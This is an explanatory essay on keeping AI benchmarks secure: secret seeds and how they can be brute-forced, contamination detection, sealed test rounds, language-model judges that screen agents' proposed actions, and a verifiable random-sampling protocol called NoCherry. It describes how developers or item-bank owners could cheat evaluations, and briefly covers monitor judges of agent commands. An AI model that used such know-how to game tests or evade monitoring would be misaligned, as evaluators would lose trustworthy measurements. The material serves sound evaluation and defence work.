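Since the generator is public, anyone who knows the seed can produce every hidden case and its answer. An attacker who has seen just one hidden case can search for the seed by running the generator with seed 0, then 1, and so on, until it produces that case.

Many programs use 32-bit seeds, which have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. An attacker who tests a million seeds a second can try them all in about 72 minutes, and on average will find the right one in half that time. A thousand computers, each working at that rate, would need about 4 seconds to try them all. The disclosed case must contain enough detail to identify one seed, but four three-digit numbers are enough to make a false match unlikely, because they have 10¹² possible combinations, over 200 times the number of seeds. With the seed, the attacker can generate every other case in the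 round.

An agent that uses a commercial model sends the first hidden case to the model developer's servers as soon as the test starts. Trashchenkov allowed each agent ten minutes per case. If the organiser ran all 41 cases one after another and each took the full ten minutes, the round would last nearly seven hours. A dishonest developer with one computer could recover a 32-bit seed in the first quarter of that time and have the answers to the remaining cases ready.

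A 128-bit secret prevents this. It has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a million computers each making a million trials a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. The organiser must choose the secret at random, because a date or phrase is easy to guess whatever its length. The software must also use all 128 bits, but some common functions accept only 32. The organiser can also hash the secret together with each item's name to get a separate seed for each item, so that anyone who recovers one seed learns about only that item. Trashchenkov doesn't give the length of the benchmark's seeds.

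### Why a disclosed seed is spent

After a round, outsiders may want the seed to check the scores. Publishing it reveals all of that round's questions and answers, which developers could use to train their next models. Trashchenkov therefore considers a seed no longer usable once the organiser discloses the round, and calls for a new seed on an isolated computer for each new leaderboard. Until the round is disclosed, only summary scores are public, because an agent's answer to a hidden case could reveal the solution.

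I would retire the seed after one round even if nobody publishes it, because the developers' servers have already received the cases. A new model then faces different cases from an old one, so the organiser has to run the old model on the new cases to compare them fairly.

The organiser can also publish a commitment to the seed before the round. A 32-bit seed needs a salt, because an attacker could otherwise hash all 4.3 billion possible values and find the seed before seeing any test cases. The commitment doesn't stop an organiser from privately trying many seeds and committing to the one that gives a favoured model the best score. To prevent that, the seed has to come from public randomness.

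### PARAMETR-Bench publishes half of its seeds

A seeded generator can also help detect leaks. *PARAMETR-Bench*, which a particle physicist released in 2026, generates invented scientific measurements for AI agents to analyse. In one of its four tasks, the agent estimates how fast the universe is expanding from data on fictitious galaxies. The generator draws the expansion rate from a range centred away from the real value, so an agent can't earn marks by reciting the textbook figure. The generator also fills in the marking criteria, such as the range within which an estimate for a particular galaxy must fall, so a mistake in the generator would also affect the criteria.

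In May 2026, the physicist tested several models on two sets of four seeds each, then deliberately published one set. The public files contain the data, the questions and the marking criteria with the correct answers for seeds 10 to 13. Future models may well pick them up from the web. If a later model does much better on these seeds than on the private ones, it has probably trained on the published answers. ImageNet V2 and GSM1k attempted a similar comparison, but their researchers could not be sure the old and new items were equally hard. Here, one program with the same settings produced both sets, so they can differ in difficulty only by chance.

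With so few seeds, chance still has a large effect on scores. Each set has 16 cases (four seeds for each of four tasks), marked against about 1,900 criteria in total. But an agent that misreads an image at the start will fail many later criteria for the same reason, so the effective sample size is much closer to 16 than to 1,900.

Suppose a model's score varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 25 points. With n cases in each set, the tester has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of

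2.8 × 25 × √(2/n)

points. For 16 cases this is 25 points. Detecting a 10-point gap would take 98 cases in each set, or about 25 seeds per task, and detecting a 5-point gap would take nearly 400 cases. If the tester wrongly treated the 1,900 criteria as independent, the detectable gap would seem to be under 5 points. As with FrontierMath, adding private items alone would not be enough: the 16 public cases keep the detectable gap above 17 points.

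The scores from May 2026 help the tester correct for chance differences in difficulty. If the older models did 6 points better on the public seeds, the tester can subtract those 6 points from a newer model's gap. A result that shows no gap will be harder to interpret. The developer may have filtered out the files, or the model may have read them too few times for its score to rise, as happened in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment. The private cases have also passed through the developers' servers, and training on both sets would raise both scores and hide the leak.

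*CapBencher*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, instead uses the answer key to detect contamination. For each question, the benchmark's author prepares several logically correct answers and randomly picks one as the official solution. Even a perfect model can match it only by chance, so with two correct answers per question, a model without access to the key should get at most about half of the questions right. If a model gets 65 out of 100, the key has almost certainly leaked, since luck alone would produce a score that high about twice in a thousand tries. This method needs no second set of questions, and it also works when a developer has learned the key gradually from repeated scores. However, it makes comparisons between uncontaminated models noisier, because about half of a perfect model's answers count as wrong.

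### Practising on the public generator

Neither alarm goes off if a developer runs the public generator with its own seeds and trains a model on the results. This is distributional contamination, and keeping the test seed secret doesn't prevent it. The training raises scores on public and private seeds alike, and it teaches the model nothing about a random answer key.

Trashchenkov's solvers are also public, so an agent with an internet connection could download the right one and run it on the hidden case without practising first. The benchmark's sandbox keeps the evaluator out of the agent's working folder, but Trashchenkov warns that a determined search of the same computer might still find it.

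Training on generated problems is already common. *TRON* (2026) offers 520 generators of visual puzzles for training models, and *Reasoning Core* (2026) does the same for a broad range of text problems. *GTAGym* (2026) uses a single set of templates for both training and testing agents in video-game scenes. Each template fixes the scene, the rules and the marking, while the seed determines values within limits that the user sets, such as a driving route of 200 to 500 metres with two to five turns. Game researchers have long trained agents on generated levels because, according to *DiscoGen* (2026), such agents learn to handle the whole range of levels, not just the ones they have seen. This is a problem for testers, because new seeds produce levels from that same range.

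Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, measured how far the benefit of practice extends. They wrote 40 generators of mathematics problems and trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 problems at a time, rewarding it for correct answers. Then they gave it four kinds of new problem:

- fresh problems from the same template at the same difficulty;
- harder problems from the same template;
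- problems that combine two skills the model had practised separately;
- problems that look familiar but need a different method.

On new problems of the kind it had practised, the model gained 61 points on logic puzzles and 31 on geometry. On harder problems, it gained 53 points on the puzzles but only 8 on geometry. A tester who changed only the seed would have reported the 31-point geometry gain and missed how little of it carried over to harder problems. Practising two skills separately rarely helped the model combine them.

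After training, the model scored near zero on most problems that needed a different method from the one it had practised. In one example, it practised on cubic equations that it could solve by testing a list of candidate roots, and was then given x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, which needs a clever substitution. The model had mostly scored near zero on these changed problems before training too, so they may just have been too hard for a model of that size. Problems about the rank of a matrix were an exception. The untrained model did fairly well on the changed version, and practice on the ordinary version lowered its score.

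Other experiments found that practice taught more general skills. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) released over 100 generators for training and tested a model with 3 billion parameters on types of problem it had not practised. After training on algorithmic puzzles, its score on algebra rose from 24 to 53 per cent. After training on generated mathematics, its score rose from 48.5 to 58.2 per cent on MATH, the set of competition problems that Schaeffer and colleagues used. The same mathematics training raised another company's model by only 1.1 points on MATH, which could be chance, and neither model improved clearly on GSM8K. Some other scores fell slightly, such as the score on abstract visual puzzles after training on algebra.

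Practising on a generator may improve a model as well as its score, and redrawing the numbers won't show whether the model itself has improved. Practising the short-circuit formula is ordinary study if the test is meant to measure only that skill. But if the average over 41 families is meant to show that an agent is a competent power engineer, practice on those 41 templates inflates it.

A model can do better on settings it has seen often, even when a test has an unlimited supply of items. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) proposes a test based on the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The test can use endless different texts, and the rule is the same for every shift. In December 2024, Musawi and Lu tested GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models. With ordinary English words, it got 82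 per cent right for a shift of 3, the most common shift on the web, but 40 per cent for a shift of 6 and 34 per cent for a shift of 9. With nonsense words, it got 16 to 20 per cent right at every shift.

Musawi and Lu require that contamination give no advantage on a contamination-resistant benchmark. Their results show that the cipher doesn't fully meet this standard, because a tester who drew every item with a shift of 3 would have badly overrated the model. Power-system cases that stay within about 20% of a published example could have the same fault.

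An organiser can guard against practice on the public generator by keeping some whole families secret, ideally ones a second author wrote. A commitment to their code would let outsiders check afterwards that nobody changed it, although they could not look for mistakes in advance. The organiser should then report the score on new numbers separately from the score on new templates. A lower score on the new templates may only mean that they are harder, as ImageNet V2's photographs were. If one system drops by 30 points and others with similar scores drop by 5, practice is the likelier explanation.

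## Sealed tests when a small team builds both the system and the test

In most research groups, the same few people build the system, write the test and run it, with no second author to write secret task families and no outside office to hold the questions. They can still approximate an independent test if they fix every choice before they generate the test items and analyse the results only once.

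### HydroJEV's sealed rounds

*HydroJEV* (Mu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a fast AI model could help water network operators work out what caused an alarm. The model, Jev, from TypeSafe AI, takes about a second to give a probability for each answer on a fixed list. Each test item is a six-hour record of sensor readings from a simulated network called C-Town. Jev chooses between four causes: a cyberattack, a physical fault such as a burst pipe, a normal change such as higher demand, or a faulty sensor.

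The team didn't build Jev, but it wrote the question Jev answers, the correction it applies to Jev's probabilities, a competing set of hand-written rules, and the program that simulates the attacks and faults. It could easily have adjusted the question until the scores looked good. To prevent this, it worked in *sealed rounds*:

1. The team froze the design and hashed the question, the source code and the analysis script.
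2. It generated the test items from seeds that no earlier set had used.
3. The script analysed the answers once. It refuses to overwrite its own output, so a second run can't quietly replace the first.
4. The used set became development data for later rounds.

The team also kept a *record of design exposure*, a list of the data it had already seen when it finalized each design. Without such a record, a reader can't tell whether a "new" method's score depends on what the team learned in earlier rounds.

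The scores below are macro-F1, where 1 is perfect. For each cause, precision P is the share of the method's verdicts for that cause that are correct, and recall R is the share of that cause's cases that the method finds. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 is the average F1 over the four causes. Each round had one set of familiar event types, which also appeared in the development data, and one set from a new family of events.

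| Round | What the team had seen | Familiar events: items, Jev, rules | New family: items, Jev, rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training and development sets | 40, 0.620, 0.557 | 40, 0.556, 0.412 |
| 2 | Also round 1 | 200, 0.628, 0.606 | 200, 0.434, 0.478 |
| 3 | Also round 2 | 199, 0.628, 0.602 | 200, 0.577, 0.641 |
| 4 | Round 2 for design, round 3 for confirmation | 200, 0.644, 0.590 | 200, 0.489, 0.474 |

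None of the differences between Jev and the rules is statistically significant. Round 1 was too small to be much use by itself. Jev scored 0.144 higher than the rules on the new family, but with 40 items the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.044 to 0.325. Round 2 used 200 fresh items from the same family, and Jev scored 0.044 lower than the rules.

### A gain that disappeared in round 4

The team then built a first combination of the methods, which accepted Jev's verdict whenever the verdict was a harmless cause (a normal change or a faulty sensor) and used the rules otherwise. On the four sets from rounds 2 and 3, it averaged 0.047 above the rules and 0.049 above Jev. On the two fresh sets of round 4, it scored 0.001 below the rules and 0.035 below Jev.

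Overfitting explains some of this, because the team had designed the combination on round 2. But the largest gain over the rules, 0.098, came from a round 3 set that the team had not used in the design. On the matching set in round 4, the combination scored 0.011 below the rules. Judging by the width of the round 4 interval, the two results differ by about three standard errors, which is a large difference even allowing for 0.098 being the largest of four gains. A team that stopped after one successful confirmation would have reported an improvement that it could not repeat.

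A more cautious combination accepted a harmless verdict only when Jev and the rules agreed, and sent all other items to GLM-5.2, a large language model that takes about 30 seconds per item. Before checking the combination on round 3, the team required it to score no more than 0.03 below GLM-5.2 alone and to settle at least 15 per cent of items without GLM-5.2. The team generated the round 4 sets only after the combination passed, using seeds reserved in advance. On those sets, it scored 0.011 and 0.016 above GLM-5.2 alone and settled 34.5 and 38 per cent of items without it.

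Reserving the seeds commits a team to the items those seeds produce, so it can't try several seeds and keep the one with the most flattering results. But the team knows the seeds and has the generator, so it could still look at the items early. The hashes don't prevent this either, and they convince outsiders only if someone outside the team received them at the time.

The team lost a favourable result because it had registered its tests in advance. Round 5 applied the frozen design to another simulated network, Net3. The team had registered eight tests for that round, then excluded the four that concerned a third network, Net1. It kept the stricter correction for eight tests, and one Net3 result, with a p-value of 0.0117, missed the resulting threshold of 0.0083. Correcting for only the four remaining tests would have raised the threshold to 0.0167, and the result would have passed. Mu and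 colleagues report it as not met. Excluded sets also belong in the record of exposure, because anyone who has seen their results can use what they learned in the next design.

### What the look-alike events added

Round 4 added a new family of events, each of which resembles an event with a different cause. A pump that trips looks like an attacker's false report of a stopped pump, and a disguised attack on the pumps looks like an operator's routine switch from one pump to another. The team had not used these events in any design step. GLM-5.2 scored 0.735 on the familiar events and 0.549 on the look-alikes, and a conventional classifier trained on 200 labelled examples scored 0.887 and 0.726.

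The cautious combination passed its test on this family, but 32 of the 76 items it settled as harmless were misjudged, including 21 that concerned attacks. GLM-5.2 alone flagged 20 of the 50 look-alike attacks as serious, while the combination flagged only 15. On the familiar events, the number flagged fell only from 39 to 37.

 

Macro-F1 did not show this loss. A method's recall for attacks falls by the same amount whether it mistakes an attack for a burst pipe or for a change in demand, but only the second mistake leaves the operator with nothing to investigate. Sealing a round stops a team from changing its measure after seeing the results, but the measure may still leave out what matters most.

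Results on the new families also qualify the study's main claim, that Jev beats the trained classifier by 0.36 to 0.42 on event types missing from the classifier's training data. The team measured this by removing one familiar event type at a time and retraining the classifier. Bursts were the only physical fault in the training data, so removing them left the classifier with no example of that cause and no way to name it. On the four sets from new families, where the classifier had examples of all four causes, it averaged 0.69 against Jev's 0.51. Mu and colleagues report this result and say that Jev's advantage doesn't extend to new families.

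The team that wrote Jev's question also created the look-alike events, so they can't show whether its idea of an attack matches a real one. All the data are simulated. On Net1, the generator also redrew any burst that triggered none of the consistency checks, taking 161 draws to get 50 bursts. This filtering is fine for testing what to do after an alarm, but a utility would want to know that the checks missed about two in three bursts.

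### Judges that could see the project's notes

Small teams can also use a language model as the independent party. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) asked several models to judge 1,119 actions proposed by AI agents, such as commands that might delete a database. The judges could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. Yang compared them with a rule-based filter from Yang's earlier project, so it mattered that the judges had no information about the study.

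Three of the judges were Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) that Yang ran through a coding assistant. A search of the prompts for 17 banned terms found none, but the coding assistant had added its own text to what the models received. Yang inspected this text and found the titles of nine notes from the project's memory. The titles named the software under study, the intended place of publication and the two test conditions, but not the hypothesis, the right answers or any other judge's verdicts.

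Yang withdrew the claim that the judges had seen no mention of the study, then collected the judgements again in a session without the project's memory. Matching hashes confirmed that the prompts, seed and batches were the same. The new session's context still contained two unrelated titles and a description of a general-purpose skill.

The table compares the two collections on the 189 actions from one of the study's three sources. The last column covers about 100 actions and shows how often a judge gave the same verdict when it saw an action alone as when it saw it in a batch of ten.

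| Judge | Same verdict with and without the notes | Same verdict alone and in a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 84.7% | 84.0% |
| Sonnet | 92.1% | 83.7% |
| Opus | 94.7% | 90.0% |

Removing the notes changed no more verdicts than changing the batch size did, so the titles probably had little effect. A third collection under unchanged conditions would strengthen the comparison by showing how often the judges' verdicts change anyway. Haiku's 29 changed verdicts could bias the result if they all went the same way, but would do little harm if they cancelled out.

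Yang had requested Claude Opus 5 as the judge, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the switch showed up only in the log of which model served each call. Yang had declared in advance that only verdicts from the version that answered most batches would count. That rule would have left 279 of the 560 dangerous actions for the main analysis, so Yang dropped it and disclosed the change. The decision was reasonable, but an outside examiner could have refused to allow it.

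### Keeping a model that writes items blind

A model that writes test items needs at least as much isolation as a judge, because a biased writer affects every score on the test. In an ordinary design leak, knowledge of the test reaches the developer. Here the danger is that knowledge of the system reaches the item author. The model needs the subject, the source material, the format and the intended difficulty, but the team should keep the following from it:

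- the system's code, which would let it write items that suit the methods the system uses;
- the system's prompts, whose wording and definitions it might copy into the items;
- logs of the system's failures, which could lead it to avoid the weak spots or to aim at them;
- the workspace's memory, including note titles, file names and earlier conversations.

Running the test from a new account on a machine without the project's files is safer than telling the model to ignore project material. The team should save everything the model receives, not just the prompt, and log which version of the model answers.

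### Whether items favour the model that wrote them

Keeping a test sealed doesn't help if the model that writes it also takes it. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write 1,854 multiple-choice questions from five textbooks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 check them. Both models were also among the twelve tested.

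Experts found 3 wrong answers in the key when they checked a random sample of 202 questions. They found 2 more in a second sample of 88 questions on which Gemini or Claude had been marked wrong. Checking those questions is a sensible way to look for faulty answers, but it misses errors that would favour the model that wrote the answer. If Gemini writes a wrong answer into the key, and both Gemini and Claude give that answer when tested, both score a point and the question never enters the second sample, while a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

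Two models can make the same mistake without any contact because they learn from much of the same public text. A topic that is rare in that text, or an error that many pages repeat, can mislead both. Two of Yang's judges each missed 10.5 per cent of the dangerous actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1 per cent of the time, but they did so 5.2 per cent of the time. Those two judges came from the same company, but a DeepSeek model's misses also overlapped with those of the OpenAI and Anthropic judges more than chance would explain. Yang also cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), which found that models from different companies agree in most cases where both are wrong.

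Some of this overlap arises because certain items are hard for every model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each miss 80 per cent of the hardest tenth of items and 2 per cent of the rest, and that their errors are otherwise independent. Each misses 9.8 per cent overall, and both miss the same item 6.4 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.02²), compared with 1.0 per cent if all items were equally hard. Yang tried to separate difficulty from other causes, but the share attributed to difficulty ranged from 32 to 62 per cent depending on the method. Whatever the cause, a test's author gets only a weak check on one model by using a second.

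To measure favouritism directly, a second model has to write a matching set from the same chapters, and both models have to take both sets. Let s(A, B) be model A's score on items that model B wrote. Then

combined author advantage = [s(A, A) − s(B, A)] − [s(A, B) − s(B, B)].

If Gemini beats GPT-5.4 by 75 to 70 on items Gemini wrote and loses by 71 to 72 on items GPT-5.4 wrote, the combined advantage from writing the items is 5 − (−1), or 6 points. That is about 3 points for each model if they benefit equally. General differences in the models' ability or the sets' difficulty cancel out. With 970 items per set, the size of Islam and colleagues' machine-learning test, and scores near 70 per cent, the standard error is at most about 3 points, so this comparison would reliably detect a combined advantage of about 8 points. A second set would be affordable, since all 1,854 questions cost $515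 to generate.

### Five held-out specifications

A sealed set can be very small even if it contains hundreds of items. *EduPluginBench* (Kadir, 2026) presents a series of automatic checks for educational plugins (add-on programs for learning platforms) and a benchmark to test them. The benchmark has 30 specifications, six for each of five plugin types, and each specification describes what one plugin should do. A frozen seed selected one specification of each type for the held-out set, so Kadir could not pick the easiest five.

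Each held-out specification had four correct plugins, and Kadir planted twelve different defects in each plugin, one per copy. This produced 20 correct plugins and 240 defective ones. The checks caught all 240 defects and rejected none of the correct plugins. When all n results are successes, the lower end of the 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, is

n/(n + 3.84).

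The lower limit is 98.4 per cent for 240 defects and 83.9 per cent for 20 correct plugins, so the checks might still reject up to 16.1 per cent of correct plugins. Both calculations treat the plugins as independent, although every group of four shares a specification. To estimate how often the checks would work flawlessly on a new specification, n is 5 and the lower limit is 57 per cent. Raising that limit to 90 per cent would require the checks to work flawlessly on 35 specifications, more than the whole benchmark contains.

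Another result shows how misleading an interval can be with so few specifications. On the eight kinds of defect Kadir had reserved for the held-out set, the full series of checks caught 75.0 percentage points more than conventional checks did, with a 95 per cent interval from 75.0 to 75.0. Kadir calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing five specifications at random from the five, with repeats allowed, and averaging the results. The difference was 75.0 points in every specification, so every average was the same. Kadir warns that this doesn't mean the uncertainty is zero.

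The seed also couldn't make the held-out specifications independent of Kadir, who had designed all 30, along with the defects and the checks. Kadir therefore tried two outside sources. Two language models wrote 600 plugins, but none passed the most basic stage, so they provided no evidence about the later checks. Kadir also ran a general-purpose security scanner on 16 published vulnerabilities in Moodle, a widely used learning platform, and it found none of them. In Kadir's benchmark, the security checks had caught all 174 planted security defects. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the scanner used different rules for a different programming language, and the Moodle test didn't include the checks written specially for educational plugins.

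## NoCherry, a public random draw from a secret bank

When a small team hashes its files and freezes its seeds, outsiders still have to trust that it did so before it knew the results. Similarly, outsiders who can't see a secret item bank have to take its owner's word that the items are good. Publishing the whole bank would let them check but would ruin the test. Publishing a sample keeps most of the bank secret, but an owner who chooses the sample can choose the best items.

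Suppose that 20 of the pharmacist's 100 questions have wrong answers in the key. If she shows ten of the other 80, her bank looks perfect. A random sample of ten would include at least one wrong answer about 90 per cent of the time, but nobody can tell from the ten questions whether she drew them at random. If an auditor draws them instead, readers have to trust the auditor. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) proposes a protocol called NoCherry, in which neither the owner nor an auditor chooses the sample. The owner first fixes the contents of the bank, and then a public random value that nobody could have predicted determines which questions are drawn.

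### Lotteries, dice and beacons

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, already draws samples in this order when it picks ten members of its nominations committee by lot each year. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes the method. The administrator publishes a numbered list of volunteers, identifies a future public lottery and specifies the calculation that will turn the lottery's numbers into ten names. After the lottery, anyone can repeat the calculation.

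The list must not change once it is public. The calculation divides a large random number by the number of volunteers and uses the remainder to pick a place on the list, so adding or deleting one name can change every selection. An administrator who could edit the list after the lottery could try different edits until a friend was selected. Eastlake therefore leaves doubtful volunteers on the list and skips any who turn out to be ineligible.

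In November 2025, Colorado election officials rolled twenty ten-sided dice at a public meeting to get a 20-digit seed, which open-source software used to choose the ballots for a recount (Colorado Department of State, *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election*, 2025). Pennsylvania livestreamed a similar roll a year later to choose batches of ballots (Pennsylvania Department of State, *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election*, 2026).

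A *randomness beacon* does the same job electronically by publishing an unpredictable random value on a fixed schedule. NIST runs one that issues a value every minute. In the procedure from NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, whoever runs the draw publishes a statement S of exactly how it will work, waits for the beacon's value R, and uses Hash(S‖R) as the seed, where ‖ joins the two strings end to end.

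A secret item bank needs more protection than a box of ballots. Election officials can keep paper ballots under guard until the dice are rolled, but the owner of a computer file can rewrite it in seconds. NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Use Cases* says that a beacon is enough if the owner can't swap the sampled items after the draw, and that otherwise the owner has to commit to them beforehand.

### Five questions through the protocol

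Suppose the pharmacist starts with a bank of five questions, A to E, and agrees to reveal two of them. Her answer key is wrong for question D, but she doesn't know it.

Her computer first hashes each file. It then picks a random 32-byte salt for each question and hashes again:

cᵢ = SHA-256(tag ‖ sᵢ ‖ hᵢ).

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, hᵢ is the hash of the file, sᵢ is the salt, and the tag is a fixed label. The five values of c go on a list in a fixed order. If she later corrects the mistake in D, the new file won't match the list.

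An earlier draft, NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Service Specification*, put unsalted hashes on the list, which would let a developer guess short or predictable items. If the pharmacist's questions all take the form "Does drug X interact with drug Y?", 1,000 common drugs make 499,500 possible questions. A developer who knew her file format could write out each one with both answers, yes and no, hash the million or so files on a laptop in about a second, and see which ones were on her list. The salts prevent this. Each question needs its own salt because the pharmacist has to publish the salts of the questions she reveals. If all five shared a salt, revealing one question would let the developer start guessing the other four.

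Next, she signs the list, along with a statement of the share of questions she will reveal (40 per cent) and the beacon that will choose them. Her computer sends the signed list to several servers run by independent organisations, which receive the hashes but not the questions. Each server records when the list arrived and later returns a signed receipt, so she cannot write the list after the draw and backdate it.

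The draw uses drand, a beacon that issues a random value every three seconds. The League of Entropy runs it on a network of computers, each with a share of a secret key. When enough of them sign the number of the current round, their signatures combine into one valid signature, and its hash is the random value. A smaller number of computers can't calculate the value early. Each round has only one valid signature, so the League can't choose the value.

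The list names the round that was current when the pharmacist signed it, and the value published two rounds later determines the selection. If a round came out at 12:00:00 and she signs one second later, the draw uses the 12:00:06 value. Servers must reject any list that arrives after 12:00:05 by their own clocks, so she has four seconds to reach them all. Using the next value, published at 12:00:03, would leave her too little time, and almost none if she signed just before it came out.

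When the value arrives, the servers combine it with the hash of the signed list to make a seed, which they use to shuffle the items. The draft specification gives a worked example for a bank of this size. The first random number, 6916673916840581544, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, so E, the item four places after the first, swaps places with A at the front. The second number is 9911365303496060051. Four items are left to choose from, and dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 3, so the draw takes A, which is now three places after the second position. The pharmacist has to reveal E and A.

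The draft used the beacon's value alone as the seed and picked positions by taking remainders, which makes some positions very slightly more likely than others. The current version adds the list's hash to the seed and discards the few random numbers that cause the unevenness.

Finally, she publishes E and A with their salts. Anyone who has these and the receipts can check the signatures and the beacon value, repeat the shuffle and recompute the hashes without contacting the servers. If she fails to produce a selected question, auditors should count it as bad. Otherwise she could withhold embarrassing questions, or pad her list with hashes of questions she never wrote.

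### The chance of drawing a bad item

The draw was fair, but it missed question D. If k of a bank's n items are bad and the draw reveals exactly m, the chance that it includes at least one bad item is

P = 1 − C(n − k, m)/C(n, m),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. Two questions out of five make ten possible pairs, and six of those leave out D, so P is 0.4.

NoCherry can also decide on each item separately, which suits an owner who registers items one at a time. The program turns the beacon value, the list's hash and the item's salted hash into a number between 0 and 2⁶⁴, and selects the item if the number falls in the lowest share p of that range. The chance of selecting at least one bad item is then

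P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The two methods usually give similar results, but with item-by-item selection the number of revealed items varies and may be zero. In a bank of 100 items with a 1 per cent chance each, no items are revealed 37 per cent of the time. If half of the items are bad, this method therefore has a 0.395 probability of revealing a bad item, compared with 0.5 for a fixed sample of one.

Karamuk and colleagues consider a bank of 1,000 items, of which the owner reveals 100. If ten items are bad, the chance of drawing at least one of them is 0.653, so the owner has about a 0.35 chance of escaping detection. The table gives this chance for other numbers of bad items. The last column applies if the owner can make five secret draws and show only the best.

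| Bad items among 1,000 | Escape, one draw | Escape, best of five draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99999 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.0045 | 0.022 |

The size of the bank makes little difference if the owner reveals the same share. With ten bad items among 10,000 and 1,000 revealed, the chance of finding at least one is 0.651. By the same formula, if 100 items are revealed from a bank of 1,000 and all are good, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 28 items in the bank are bad.

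A random sample is therefore much better at exposing a common fault than a rare one. A random sample of ten from FrontierMath's 350 problems would have had a 99.6 per cent chance of including at least one of the 147 that Epoch AI later corrected or removed. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every bad item they see, and FrontierMath's own reviewers had missed many. Even if reviewers noticed only half of the faults they saw, a sample of ten would have given them about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one.

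For rare faults, the threat of a penalty may matter more than the odds of detection. Suppose an owner gains G by getting one bad item past the auditors and loses R if they catch it. The owner can expect no gain from cheating if p, the share of items revealed, is at least G/(G + R). If 10 per cent are revealed, the penalty must therefore be at least nine times the gain. This assumes that the owner cares only about the average outcome and that somebody can impose the penalty.

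### Drawing again until the sample looks good

Even if each draw is fair, a dishonest owner can cheat by making several. Reordering the items, changing the salts or changing one dummy item gives the list a new hash, which produces a new sample. The owner can register five such lists within a few seconds, look at all five samples and show the auditor only the one without bad items.

If the chance that one draw exposes the owner is P, the chance that all g draws do is Pᵍ, and the owner escapes with probability 1 − Pᵍ. In the example with ten bad items and five draws, 0.653⁵ is about 0.12, so the owner has a 0.88 chance of escape. With a single bad item, five secret draws cut the chance of detection from one in ten to one in 100,000, and the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain to deter the owner from cheating.

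Repeated draws help the owner cheat only if the auditor sees just the draws that the owner chooses to show. NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Protocol*, which describes an earlier version, encourages the owner of a single item to register it again whenever a draw doesn't select it. Those draws all count, and after ten of them at 10 per cent, the chance that at least one has selected the item is 65 per cent.

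The current version deals with this by giving each audit a name made from the owner's public key, a title and a serial number, such as "drug questions, audit 1". An honest server registers only one list under each name. Before the draw, the auditor fixes the name and the set of servers that must all sign a receipt for the same list. The pharmacist can't get two usable samples, even if she controls every server but one, because the remaining honest server will sign a receipt for only one list.

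The owner could still register a list, see an unlucky sample, then claim that a server had failed and ask to start again under a new name. The auditor therefore queries the servers directly for lists registered under the old name. If any server holds a list that she signed, the audit uses that list, and she fails unless she can supply all the receipts and the selected items. She may use a new name only if every server responds and none holds a list under the old name. This rule is strict, because an honest owner also fails if one server breaks down at the wrong moment.

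The rule also works only if someone controls identities. Anyone can create as many signing keys as they like, so an auditor who accepts any key or name has no protection against repeated draws. Karamuk and colleagues plan to use NoCherry in a video benchmark where each participating institution joins by invitation and runs one server under one identity.

### Tests of timing and agreement

Naming the round in the signed list also prevents an accidental second draw. If each server used the first beacon value published after the list arrived, a list that reached one server at 12:00:02.9 and another at 12:00:03.1 would get two different samples, and the owner could choose between them.

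Karamuk and colleagues tested how often this would happen by running three servers on a local test system with the live drand beacon and artificial delays. The servers used different rounds in 30 of 60 trials when arrivals were spread over 1.5 seconds, and in all 60 when they were spread over three seconds. Across all delays, the servers used different rounds in 211 of 420 trials, and 208 of those produced different samples.

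They then ran 630 trials with the round named in the list, many of them deliberately late. The servers accepted 807 of the 1,890 submissions, and every accepted one used the right round. Correct servers can't use different rounds under this rule, because the list fixes the round, so the result mainly shows that the program follows the rule.

When the owner's program took the current round from a public relay, which often lagged behind the beacon, only 39 of 70 honest lists reached every server in time. When it also consulted its own clock, 126 of 140 did, and all 14 failures came with artificial spreads of 2.5 or 3 seconds. The tests did not measure delays between distant servers or errors between independent clocks. Using a value from a minute later in the draw would prevent most of these failures, and few audits are too urgent to wait that long.

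NoCherry takes little computing time. A laptop salted and hashed a list of 100,000 items in 0.2 seconds, and checked a receipt for the list in about the same time.

### What passes a fair draw

NoCherry assumes that any colluding drand computers are too few to predict drand's values, and that at least one of the required servers is honest and has a reasonably accurate clock. If all the required servers conspired with the owner, they could accept a list after the draw and backdate the receipt, and no one could tell from the receipt. Karamuk and colleagues sketch their security arguments but do not give full proofs, and nobody has yet used the current version in production.

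Even if these assumptions hold, the draw is fair only over the list the owner registered. The pharmacist's bank without questions about children would pass, because every revealed question could be sound and the missing ones can't be drawn. Before registering the list, an owner could also remove items that a favoured model gets wrong. Auditors have to compare the bank with an outside description of the subject to find such gaps. Election auditors similarly rely on a separate check that the set of ballots is complete.

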